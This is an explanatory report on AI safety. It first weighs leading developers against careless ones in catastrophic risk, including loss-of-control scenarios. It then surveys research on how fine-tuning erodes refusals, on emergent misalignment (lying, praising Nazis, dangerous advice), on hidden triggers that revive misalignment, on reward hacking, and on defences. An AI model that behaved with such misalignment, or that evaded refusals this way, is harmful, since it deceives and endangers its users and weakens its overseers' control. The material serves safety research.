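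For most accidents, total harm is roughly the sum, over all developers, of each one's accident rate multiplied by how much people use its models. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or an agent deletes a customer's files, the harm falls mainly on that developer's users, and a better chatbot at another company doesn't prevent it. A careless company with few users therefore adds little to the total, and a small improvement at a company with many users can prevent more harm than a large improvement at a start-up.

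A very public accident could also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, and compares this with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. In this way the industry's reputation depends on its least careful developer, even if the amount of physical harm doesn't.

Misuse comes closer to a true weakest-link problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin pointed out that people who want help with a biological attack can look for the model with the fewest safeguards. If one careless developer's capable model will help them, it makes little difference how firmly other models refuse. But a hobbyist's small model may be no use to a terrorist even if it has no safeguards,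 so the relevant developer is the least careful one above some level of capability, and that level differs from one kind of attack to another.

Loss of control is harder to classify because the answer depends on what happens after a system escapes. If one uncontrolled system can do irreversible damage before anyone stops it, a single failure by any developer is enough to compromise overall safety. If other AI systems can find and contain it, overall safety depends more on the strongest defender, as in the best-shot case.

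Overall safety may instead depend only on the first sufficiently advanced system. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which competitors choose how much speed to give up for safety, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. A careless developer can directly cause a disaster only if it wins, but it makes the leader less safe even when it loses, because the leader cuts corners to stay ahead of it.

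These cases need different laws. When efforts add up, Varian finds that a court or regulator should put the whole cost of a failure on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, which for AI would often be a large upstream developer. This doesn't work in the weakest-link case, where everyone should be held to a standard of due care and be liable for falling below it. A law like SB 53, which covers only the largest developers, is therefore better suited to accidents than to misuse.

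Setting a low standard for downstream developers alone may be worse than setting none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models how the developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it bargain over sharing revenue. In this model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can backfire, whereas appropriate rules for both parties can improve safety as well as performance. The result is theoretical and may not apply to people who download an open-weight model under a standard licence, because they never bargain with its developer.

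### Two worlds with nearly the same total risk

It is easy to confuse "one failure is enough" with "only the weakest link matters". In Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, improving anyone other than the weakest contributor does nothing. But if every developer has some chance of causing a catastrophe, each of them adds to the total. Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe over some period. If the developers' failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

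total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one developer avoids catastrophe, and the brackets multiplied together give the chance that all of them do.

Here are two invented worlds, each with a leader and five followers. In world one, the leader is careful and has a 2% risk, while each follower has a 5% risk. The total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95⁵, or about 24%. Halving the leader's risk lowers the total by 0.8 percentage points, while halving every follower's risk lowers it by 10.5 points. Even halving a single follower's risk lowers it by 2 points.

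In world two, the leader reaches dangerous capabilities first and has a 20% risk. If it comes through safely, it builds defences that cut each follower's risk to 1%. The total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99⁵, again about 24%. Halving the leader's risk now lowers the total by 9.5 percentage points, compared with only 1.9 for halving the followers' risk.

The two worlds differ both in how risky the leader is and in whether it can defend others. Changing one of these at a time separates their effects:

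| Leader's risk | Each follower's risk | Total | Reduction from halving the leader's risk | Reduction from halving all followers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (world one) | 5% | 24.2% | 0.8 points | 10.5 points |
| 20% | 5% (no defences) | 38.1% | 7.7 points | 8.6 points |
| 20% (world two) | 1% (with defences) | 23.9% | 9.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 2% | 1% (with defences) | 6.8% | 1.0 points | 2.4 points |

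Without defences, the followers as a group matter slightly more than the leader even when the leader is four times as risky as any one of them. With defences and a risky leader, the leader matters five times as much as all the followers. If the leader is both safe and able to defend others, the followers again account for most of the remaining risk, but there isn't much left. Someone who thinks that leaders are dangerous and that defence works should therefore concentrate on the leader, and someone who doubts either of these has more reason to worry about followers. (What each halving would cost is another matter.)

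### What independence leaves out

Developers often use the same base models, datasets and methods, so their failures may have a common cause. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a warning that agents built partly on the same components could share vulnerabilities, and finds that very little research connects this with the safety of many AI systems together. In the extreme case, all five followers in world one inherit the same flaw and either fail together or not at all. They then count as one developer with a 5% risk, and the total falls from 24% to about 7%. Halving the followers' risk still lowers the total more than halving the leader's (2.5 points against 1), but the advantage is much smaller than before.

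A shared flaw is worse if it also affects the leader, because world two depends on the leader's systems to contain everyone else's failures. If the leader's systems have learned the same bad tendencies as everyone else's, they may fail at the same time.

Developers also affect one another's risks. A leader that publishes a good technique may make its followers safer, and one that slows down to be careful may let a less careful developer take the lead. Anthropic gave the second possibility as a reason for revising its safety policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is Polborn's problem from a leading company's point of view. Anthropic has a commercial interest in not pausing, and it conceded that the situation hadn't yet arisen.

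Finally, each pᵢ covers a whole period, so the formula does not account for the order of events, which may matter a great deal. If a follower reaches a dangerous capability a year after the leader, the world has had a year to prepare. The formula also gives every catastrophe the same weight, but a failure in a more capable system may be harder to recover from.

### The argument for the least careful developer

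The argument for concentrating on the least careful developer has four premises:

1. One failure can cause a catastrophe whatever the other developers do.
2. Dangerous capabilities reach careless developers before anyone has adequate defences.
3. At least one of those developers will be careless enough to fail.
4. Careful work at the leader does not, by itself, make the others careful.

If all four are true, a perfectly safe leader only delays the catastrophe.

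The best evidence concerns the spread of capabilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on computing for training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time as chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

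Pilz and colleagues call this fall in the price of a given level of performance the access effect. Large companies can train a model with a new capability first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can use the capability immediately, including people who could never have afforded to train the model. Because fast followers are only months behind, it is reasonable to expect most capabilities to spread quickly.

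A short lag matters only if defences take longer to put in place. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the success of society's protective measures depends on how much time passes between a leading laboratory telling governments about a dangerous capability and malicious or irresponsible people getting it. The paper adds that the spread of capabilities can also help by strengthening defences against misuse. For example, a software company can use a widely available model to find and fix flaws in its own code.

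Even a large group of careful developers can produce one bad decision. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action without the others' consent. If they all judge the action's dangers imperfectly, a larger group is more likely to contain someone who mistakenly thinks it is safe. Total risk in the formula also grows with the number of developers. Fifty developers with an independent risk of just 1% each would produce a total risk of nearly 40%, higher than in either of the invented worlds.

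The fourth premise is true of a leader that keeps its methods to itself, but leaders can try to spread them. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that the most exciting part of Anthropic's strategy for him was making safety measures cheap and practical, then getting other companies to adopt them. He largely agreed that the measures would make little difference if only Anthropic used them. If that strategy works, leading developers may do some of the best work on safety techniques for careless ones.

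That leaves the claim that one failure is enough, which the argument for the leader directly disputes.

### The argument for the leader

Falling costs help followers catch up, but they also let leaders move ahead, because the same money trains a better model each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. The companies that spend the most have also increased their spending faster than others and kept some of their best algorithms secret, so they are likely to be the first to build models that can, for example, find serious flaws in computer systems or evade human control.

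The leader is at risk because it meets a danger before anyone has learned to handle it. It may not notice that it has built something dangerous. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after the model is widely available. This is why the leader is assumed to face a high risk in world two. A follower that copies the capability later can at least read about what went wrong.

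If the leader develops a new capability safely, it has what Pilz and colleagues call a critical period before the capability spreads. During that time, it can warn governments and use its stronger models for defence. For example, it could offer tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, or systems that detect disinformation automatically. Even if followers nearly match its best model, the leader may have enough chips to run many more copies than they can.

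The argument is that the leader meets the danger first and is best equipped to respond, so a safe leader lowers everyone's risk. This holds only if the leader can defend others and chooses to do so. Pilz and colleagues identify several ways this could fail.

- Attack may be inherently easier than defence, in which case even a much better model may not help.
- The gap between the leader's model and the dangerous one may be too small. It is largest against individuals, and much smaller against well-funded states or irresponsible companies. It also shrinks if models approach a ceiling, beyond which extra computing brings little improvement.
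- Companies may not build the defences unless governments pay for them.
- The law may not allow some defences, or people may not want them. An AI system that protects a network may need to act on it without waiting for a human, and one that protects people from manipulation may need to read their private messages.

Leaders will find it harder to make careless developers harmless when the capability gap between them is small. Hobbyists are the easiest to defend against, but they are also the least likely to produce a very dangerous model of their own. Fast followers are much more likely to produce one, and they are the closest to the leader in capability.

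Misalignment weakens the argument further. Pilz and colleagues point out that if advanced models are hard to control, the leader may be unable to use its own for defence. It may also lose some of its advantage by putting safety ahead of capability. Even if the leader recognises that a model is uncontrollable and refuses to deploy it, falling costs will eventually let somebody else build one. The leader's caution would then provide only temporary protection, though the delay could still be valuable if researchers use it to solve the problem.

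### Most of the resources on the safe side

Karnofsky is more optimistic about containment. He describes a world in which the three most successful AI companies take reasonable safety measures, a second group further behind takes fewer, and some irresponsible developers take none. The leading companies' systems run most of the economy, have most of the resources and try to preserve the rule of law. They look for dangerous AI systems and sabotage what those systems are doing. Karnofsky says this world could still go wrong, but he doesn't see why anyone should expect it to.

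He reasons that the side with more resources usually wins. Criminals can ignore rules that bind the police, yet most countries still have fairly good rule of law. He struggles to think of cases in which a small destructive minority brought down a civilisation, and he puts the chance of a good outcome above 50% if most resources are on the safe side. He would apply this even to superintelligent AI. If a careful company builds one first, a reckless company that builds another later will be behind and have fewer resources.

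Karnofsky has a financial stake in Anthropic's success (his wife is its president and a cofounder), and this argument supports the company's strategy of staying at the frontier. The argument still deserves an answer on its merits. He openly acknowledges one of its conditions when he says he hopes the irresponsible companies are behind, "because if they're not, then we do have a problem."

Wiblin suggested several ways in which recklessness itself could bring an advantage. The company that sacrifices the least for safety could end up with the best model, or one group could pull far ahead before others had time to react. Countries could also hand military power to AI systems before they were comfortable doing so, for fear of falling behind. Karnofsky accepted that this could happen, but maintained that having most resources on the safe side made a good outcome more likely than not.

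The historical evidence is suggestive but limited. Police don't prevent every murder. They keep crime low enough for society to carry on, often by catching people afterwards, and this is little use against a harm that only has to happen once. Nor can the historical record contain a catastrophe that left no one to write it down. And the comparison assumes that the police are on the right side. If the leading companies' systems are themselves misaligned in the relevant way, the safe majority doesn't exist. (Karnofsky thinks they could be imperfectly aligned without wanting to seize power, and would then still be useful.)

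### When attack is cheaper than defence

A majority of resources also helps less if defence costs far more than attack. Varian describes a contest in which success depends on the difference between the defender's and the attacker's efforts. The outcome depends on the ratio of each side's costs to its stakes, which are what the defender could lose and what the attacker could gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If it is higher, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible, and the attacker keeps attacking.

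In an invented example, each unit of defence costs $1 million and protects something worth $1 billion, a cost-to-value ratio of 0.001. Each unit of attack also costs $1 million but would gain the attacker only $10 million, a ratio of 0.1. Because the attacker's ratio is higher, it gives up. Then a new AI tool cuts the cost of attack to $1,000 a unit. The attacker's ratio falls to 0.0001, below the defender's, and the defender now has to make its maximum effort, although neither side's resources have changed.

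Biology is the usual example of a field where attack may have this advantage. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Karnofsky calls bioweapons a theoretical example, since no such attack has threatened civilisation. Wiblin agrees that bioweapons are the strongest case against his view, but says there are plausible ideas for giving defence the advantage.

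Some defences don't depend on AI developers. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to produce a dangerous pathogen even if everyone knew how. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that such measures will become more important as smaller and smaller groups learn to train advanced models, because controls on the models themselves will become less feasible. It distinguishes between measures that discourage dangerous uses, those that block the initial harm, and those that limit the damage afterwards. If these measures work, society won't have to rely completely on either the leader or the least careful developer, but according to the paper, they will probably require deliberate action and considerable investment.

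## What does careless fine-tuning do to a model's alignment, and what cheap measures prevent it?

People who fine-tune a model can weaken its safety training by accident, and the reason lies in what fine-tuning optimises.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

Before releasing a model, the upstream developer normally trains it to refuse harmful requests. The downstream developer then brings a set of examples. Each has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions placed before the conversation), a user's message uᵢ and the desired answer aᵢ. Fine-tuning searches for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the desired answers more probable, by minimising

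− Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The fine-tuning loss is computed only on the new examples, so if none of them contains a harmful request, the loss doesn't penalize changes that happen to ruin the model's refusals.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from recent research for why refusals break so easily. Safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and training on examples that all begin by helpfully answering the question may overwrite those words. Safety training also depends on a small share of the weights. Another explanation, called "elasticity", is that pre-training involves far more data than safety training, so a model quickly slips back towards its earlier behaviour when trained further. The content of the new data matters too, including how closely it resembles the safety training data. Filters for toxic text don't catch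 the examples that weaken refusals in these ways, because they contain nothing toxic.

Researchers disagree about how far safety is confined to one part of the model. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found no clean separation between the weight changes that produce safety and those that produce capability. If that is right, a developer can't simply freeze the safety part and train the rest.

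### How much safety is lost

Qi, Zeng and colleagues were the first to measure the problem in a leading model, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat with one pass over public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The figures below are the share of replies rated 5, the most harmful.

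| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt.)

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with the official training settings. The damage was generally worse when they used a higher learning rate, which moves the weights further at each step, and smaller batches of examples. A developer who copies settings from a forum post could therefore weaken a model's safety more than these figures suggest.

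The same study also tested deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its rate to 88.8%. The measures below are meant to prevent accidents, not deliberate attacks.

Newer models have the same weakness, but the size of the loss varies enormously. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data, then averaged their refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Refusals fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on Dolly cost between 26 and 44 percentage points, while training on maths cost at most 5.6. Training on code cost Qwen3-4B just 0.3 points but took Llama-3.2-3B from 78% to 14%. (Seth and colleagues ran each case only once, and they were demonstrating their own software library.)

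The maths result is surprising because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. The two findings may be compatible, because ranking individual examples is different from comparing whole datasets. Either way, a developer can't safely use the subject of the data to predict the damage, and has to test the finished model.

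A single test may not be enough to show whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe. After training on medical data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 80% of harmful requests on one benchmark and 22% on another. Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a hurried developer might accept. But the share of its answers that justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from an already high 67% to 96%.

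A guard model can become less effective if the developer fine-tunes it. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), fine-tuning guard models on harmless data raised the overall success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so that it does harm when asked. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly without being asked, which they called emergent misalignment.

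Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user hadn't requested and the assistant didn't disclose. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

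*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's two control groups. Models trained on secure code for the same tasks stayed aligned, so coding itself wasn't the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code also appeared aligned if users in the training examples had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the implied intent mattered, because giving users insecure code they didn't ask for suggests that the assistant is malicious.

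Other kinds of flawed data have stronger effects on small models. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in four fields. On general questions, the model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on code, 20% after medical advice, 25% after legal advice and 26% after security advice. Before fine-tuning, it did so less than 0.1% of the time. Training on good answers in the same fields produced rates of 1.3% or less.

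Kaczér and colleagues also review the later explanations:

- Fine-tuning may make the model forget some of its safety training. Harmless data causes a little emergent misalignment as well, which fits this idea, but the much larger effect of flawed data suggests that forgetting is only part of the story.
- Becoming bad in general may be easier to learn than becoming bad at one thing. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general misalignment needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable.
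- Training may strengthen an internal "persona". Several groups have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as being evil. In GPT-4o, a handful of such features was enough to explain the behaviour and to turn it up or down.

The last two explanations complement each other. If a model already represents a malicious character internally, playing that character may be the easiest way to fit the flawed examples.

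Careless developers could cause emergent misalignment by accident, for example by training a model on old code full of security holes or on sales conversations in which staff misled customers. How often such data has this effect in practice is unknown, because the experiments used datasets made up entirely or mostly of flawed examples.

### Four defences on the same model

Kaczér and colleagues also compared measures a developer can apply during training. This table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B over the four flawed datasets. The last column comes from a separate, harmless task, in which the model had to learn arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped.

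| Measure | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Score on swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 34% |
| 5% ordinary good examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 34% |
| 5% good examples, chosen by a scoring method | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions | 1.6% | 1.3% | under 1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 36% |

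Each figure is based on single training runs, so small differences mean little, but the large ones show that the strongest protection isn't always the most useful.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest measure is to add examples of good behaviour to the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) added harmful requests paired with refusals to the Alpaca data and fine-tuned Meta's first Llama model, which had no safety training to lose. The model became substantially safer when these examples made up 3% of the data, but too many made it refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

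Qi and colleagues then added Bianchi's safety examples while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000, so mixing them in prevented between a third and a half of the increase.

The results for 250 and 1,000 examples differed by only one reply out of 330 requests, so a careless developer who adds a quarter of the recommended data may still get nearly all of the benefit.

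A more recent comparison, *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that Bianchi's method made Llama-3-8B much safer, with larger gains than before, but also much less accurate. Averaged over three tasks, the share of unsafe replies to malicious prompts fell from 66% to 23%, while task accuracy fell from 87% to 66%. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 76% to 29%, which is too low to be useful. However, Peng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and every other existing defence they tested on this model also lowered maths accuracy by at least 20 points. Perhaps none of them had suitable settings for the task.

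Kaczér and colleagues found no such loss on their harmless tasks. One likely reason is that they mixed in ordinary helpful answers instead of refusals. Refusals help the model keep turning down harmful requests, while ordinary answers help preserve its decent behavior more generally. A developer worried about both should probably include some of each, though neither study tested that combination.

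Random examples sometimes made the model less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore ranked each candidate example d by how much harder it was for misaligned models to predict than for the aligned one:

s(d) = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L is a model's average prediction error on the answer, and ε is a small constant that stops unusually easy examples from dominating. The method removed refusals, then kept the examples with the highest scores. This worked very well, but it requires first training several misaligned models to do the scoring. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could do this once for all its customers. A hurried developer could instead ask the original model to answer a few hundred ordinary questions and mix its replies into the fine-tuning data. This cut misaligned answers to 1.9% on average.

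Mixing adds a few per cent to training compute and nothing to the compute needed for each answer. It requires a suitable dataset and the ability to join two files. If the data already exists, the delay is at most a few hours, plus the time to check whether the model now refuses too much.

Most worryingly, mixing in good data may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a blend of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure training examples, 22% of its answers were misaligned. They saw some misalignment of this kind even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

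Training on good data after the flawed data has a milder version of the same weakness. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times its rate without it.

### Keeping the safety prompt out of training

Developers often give a chat model a system prompt that tells it to be safe. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu et al., 2024) recommends leaving this prompt out during fine-tuning and restoring it when people use the model. In tests on versions of Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, this significantly reduced the rise in unsafe answers after fine-tuning.

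The mismatch between training and use is deliberate, although developers usually try to make the two similar. The model learns its new behaviour in conversations without the safety prompt, so when developers add the prompt back, the model is more likely to return to its original behaviour. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing to keep their comparison fair, so they measured the arrangement that Lyu and colleagues advise against.

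Later research supports the general idea but points to a risk. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed training prompt can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on that prompt. A model might then lose some of its new skill when the prompt changes, so a developer should test for this before release.

This method adds no training time, and each request needs only a little extra computing to process the safety prompt. But the developer has to know which prompt the training software uses, and someone in a hurry may not notice that it inserts a default one.

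The protection disappears if whoever deploys the model forgets the safety prompt. That is a serious problem for derivative models, whose documentation tends to shrink with each generation. It is also unclear how well the method works on current models, because neither Kaczér and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues included it in their comparisons.

### Penalising drift from the original model

A developer can also make it costly for the model to change more than necessary. Kaczér and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

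L = L_task + λ × D(new model, original model)

L_task is the usual error on the new examples. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions of the next word differ on the same text. λ is the weight on D.

With λ at 0.1, this cut misaligned answers by more than 90% and left almost no incoherent ones. But the penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. The model did not learn the swapped arithmetic at all, because that task required answers different from the original model's. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, it scored slightly higher with the penalty than without it (45% against 42%). A customer-service model mostly needs to do familiar things in a particular tone, so the penalty might barely reduce its performance.

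Kaczér and colleagues consider the extra computing negligible. The larger burden is changing the training code and finding a good value for λ, which takes several trial runs because they found their results highly sensitive to such settings. A careless developer will skip those runs and keep the default value, if the fine-tuning library offers one.

The protection may also be lost when the next developer trains the model further. Kaczér and colleagues cite work in which a little more training without the penalty brought the misalignment back. A different penalty, which measured changes in the model's internal activity instead of its predictions, had almost no effect.

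Peng and colleagues offer a reason why simple penalties can fail. Each layer of a model multiplies its input h by its weights W. If both change a little, the layer's output before the final step changes by roughly

W₀Δh + ΔWh₀

where the subscript 0 marks the original values. Restricting the weight changes ΔW in one layer leaves its input free to change because of training elsewhere in the model, and restricting only the inputs on a few test prompts leaves the weights free to cause trouble on others. Their own method restricts both. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, unsafe replies fell to 10% and accuracy stayed at 88%. To use it, though, a developer must first train a separate tool on about 100 million tokens (fragments of text) to find the internal features linked to refusals. That is too much work for anyone in a hurry.

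Such results also may not carry over to other models. AsFT, which keeps weight changes close to directions associated with safety, was on average the best existing method for Llama-3-8B in Peng and colleagues' tests. But in Seth and colleagues' tests, AsFT and six other training-time defences did barely better than no defence and failed to transfer between model families, so a hurried developer can't rely on a published score for a complicated method.

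Lowering the learning rate is a cruder way to limit drift, but it needs no new code. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a higher rate increased the share of unsafe replies after ordinary fine-tuning from 53% to 80%. A rate that is too low may keep the model from learning the task, so the developer still has to compare a few settings.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer names the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then leaves that prompt out when people use the model. With the insecure code data, for instance, every training example might begin with "You are a malicious, evil assistant."

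The inoculation prompt accounts for the bad examples. An evil assistant would be expected to write insecure code, so the model can fit the examples without changing its normal character, which should return when the prompt is removed. Lyu's method also uses different prompts in training and in use, but it adds a good prompt after training instead of removing a bad one.

Adding a sentence to each example takes almost no computing or time, but choosing the right sentence takes more skill. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning "malice" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, while prompts that only mentioned being "evil" did somewhat worse. Wichers and colleagues suggest quickly testing a prompt by checking whether it makes the original model produce the unwanted behaviour. Prompts that draw out more of it usually protect better, although the correlation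 was only moderate in one of their experiments. Safety training can interfere with this test. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to draw out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused to follow them.

Inoculation doesn't seem to hurt learning. It had little effect on how well models learned swapped arithmetic, or school maths taught by reinforcement learning. Its protection is less consistent. It reduced misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B by only a third to a half, though Kaczér and colleagues found it effective in the 32-billion-parameter version. Anthropic has used inoculation in its reinforcement learning, according to Dubiński and colleagues. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work in which it only partly protected against reward hacking, where a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

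The suppressed behaviour remains in the model. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code, then found that harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring the misalignment back. They also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it gave Hitler as its name 31% of the time. Most inoculated versions almost never gave that name by default, but they did nearly every time when the training prompt was restored, and a prompt with the opposite instruction could also trigger the behaviour.

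*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps to explain these odd triggers. A prompt is more likely to revive the behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one it was in during training, even if the wording is quite different. This makes the triggers hard to guess from reading the prompts. (The evidence is a correlation in two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two behaviours.)

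Two papers try to improve the method, but both versions are harder to apply. *Don't Inoculate Everything* adds clean examples without the bad prompt, so that the model learns which traits to keep in ordinary use. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with a small trained add-on that users can't type.

The greater obstacle for careless developers is that inoculation requires knowing what is wrong with the data. A developer who has never checked the data for insecure code won't write a prompt about it. If the flawed examples are easy to identify, deleting them is usually better. Inoculation makes most sense when the same examples teach something useful and something harmful, such as conversations that solve customers' problems but flatter them too much.

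### Repairing the model afterwards

A developer who discovers the damage after training doesn't necessarily have to start again. One repair subtracts the weights of a base model from those of a safety-trained version, then adds the difference to the fine-tuned model:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (aligned weights − base weights)

The number α controls the size of the correction. Applying the correction takes seconds and needs no further training, but the developer must have both reference models, and they must match the fine-tuned model.

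Seth and colleagues used this repair method to raise the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B after code training from 14% to 68%, compared with 78% before that training. For Llama-3.1-8B after maths training, the rate rose from 78% to 97%, above the original 80%. A model that refuses more than it used to may also refuse more harmless requests. Another repair method in their tests reduced a model's score on school maths problems to zero, which a developer would have missed without testing the model's usefulness.

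### A small firm fine-tunes a customer-service model

Suppose a firm has 10,000 past conversations with customers and wants safety examples to make up 3% of the final dataset. It needs about 309 safety examples, because 309 / (10,000 + 309) ≈ 0.03.

If training would otherwise take three hours and cost $50, these examples add less than six minutes and about $1.55. Labour costs more, since writing 309 refusals at three minutes each would take over 15 hours, while downloading and checking an existing set might take one or two. The firm will probably add the examples only if somebody has already made them.

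The benefit is harder to predict. If the original model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests and fine-tuning alone would raise this to 30%, mixing would limit the rate to about 20%, assuming it removes the same proportion of the increase as it did for Qi and colleagues. That is a real improvement for very little money, but the model would still be four times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer. Leaving the safety prompt out of training and restoring it afterwards costs almost nothing more and might reduce the rate further.

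The firm should compare the original and fine-tuned models on a few hundred harmful requests, using more than one benchmark. It should also check that the model answers harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a customer asking how to kill the power to a router.

The firm also needs some test questions in the style of its own data. If staff misled customers about refunds in 200 of the 10,000 conversations, the other 9,800 might keep the model looking honest on general tests while it remains dishonest about refunds. The best response is to delete the 200, which removes 2% of the data. If the firm doesn't know they are there, asking the model a few dozen questions about refunds could reveal the problem.

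The table compares the options for such a firm. The cost and skill ratings are rough judgements that assume suitable examples and reference models already exist.

| Measure | Performance tax | Development tax | Delay | Effect | Skill required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in refusals | Disputed: none to severe, and possibly too many refusals | About 3% more training, plus finding examples | Hours | Undid 37–46% of the damage in Qi and colleagues' tests | Low |
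| Mix in ordinary good answers | Little or none | About 5% more training | Hours | Cut emergent misalignment by nearly 90% on average, but may hide some of it | Low |
| Restore the safety prompt only at use | A slightly longer prompt, and possibly some lost skill | Almost none | Minutes | Significant on models from 2023 and 2024, unclear on current ones | Low, but requires control of the prompts |
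| Penalise drift in predictions | Small on familiar tasks, severe on unfamiliar ones | Changes to code and trial runs | Days | Cut emergent misalignment by over 90% | Medium to high |
| Inoculation prompt | Little or none | Finding the flaw and choosing a prompt | Hours to days | Cut emergent misalignment by a third to a half in a small model | Medium |
| Add back the safety weights | Varies, possibly too many refusals | Almost none | Minutes, plus testing | Raised refusals from 14% to 68% in one severe case | Medium |

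## Can the original developer build in safety that survives careless use?

Safety measures taken during fine-tuning protect a model only if the fine-tuner knows about them and uses them. If the original developer does the work before publishing the weights, everyone downstream benefits without doing anything. In the formula that multiplies effect, adoption and fidelity, both adoption and fidelity rise to 100% downstream, because nobody there has anything to adopt or get wrong. One decision can also reach many models: a safeguard in IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, would have started out in all 146 of its known descendants.

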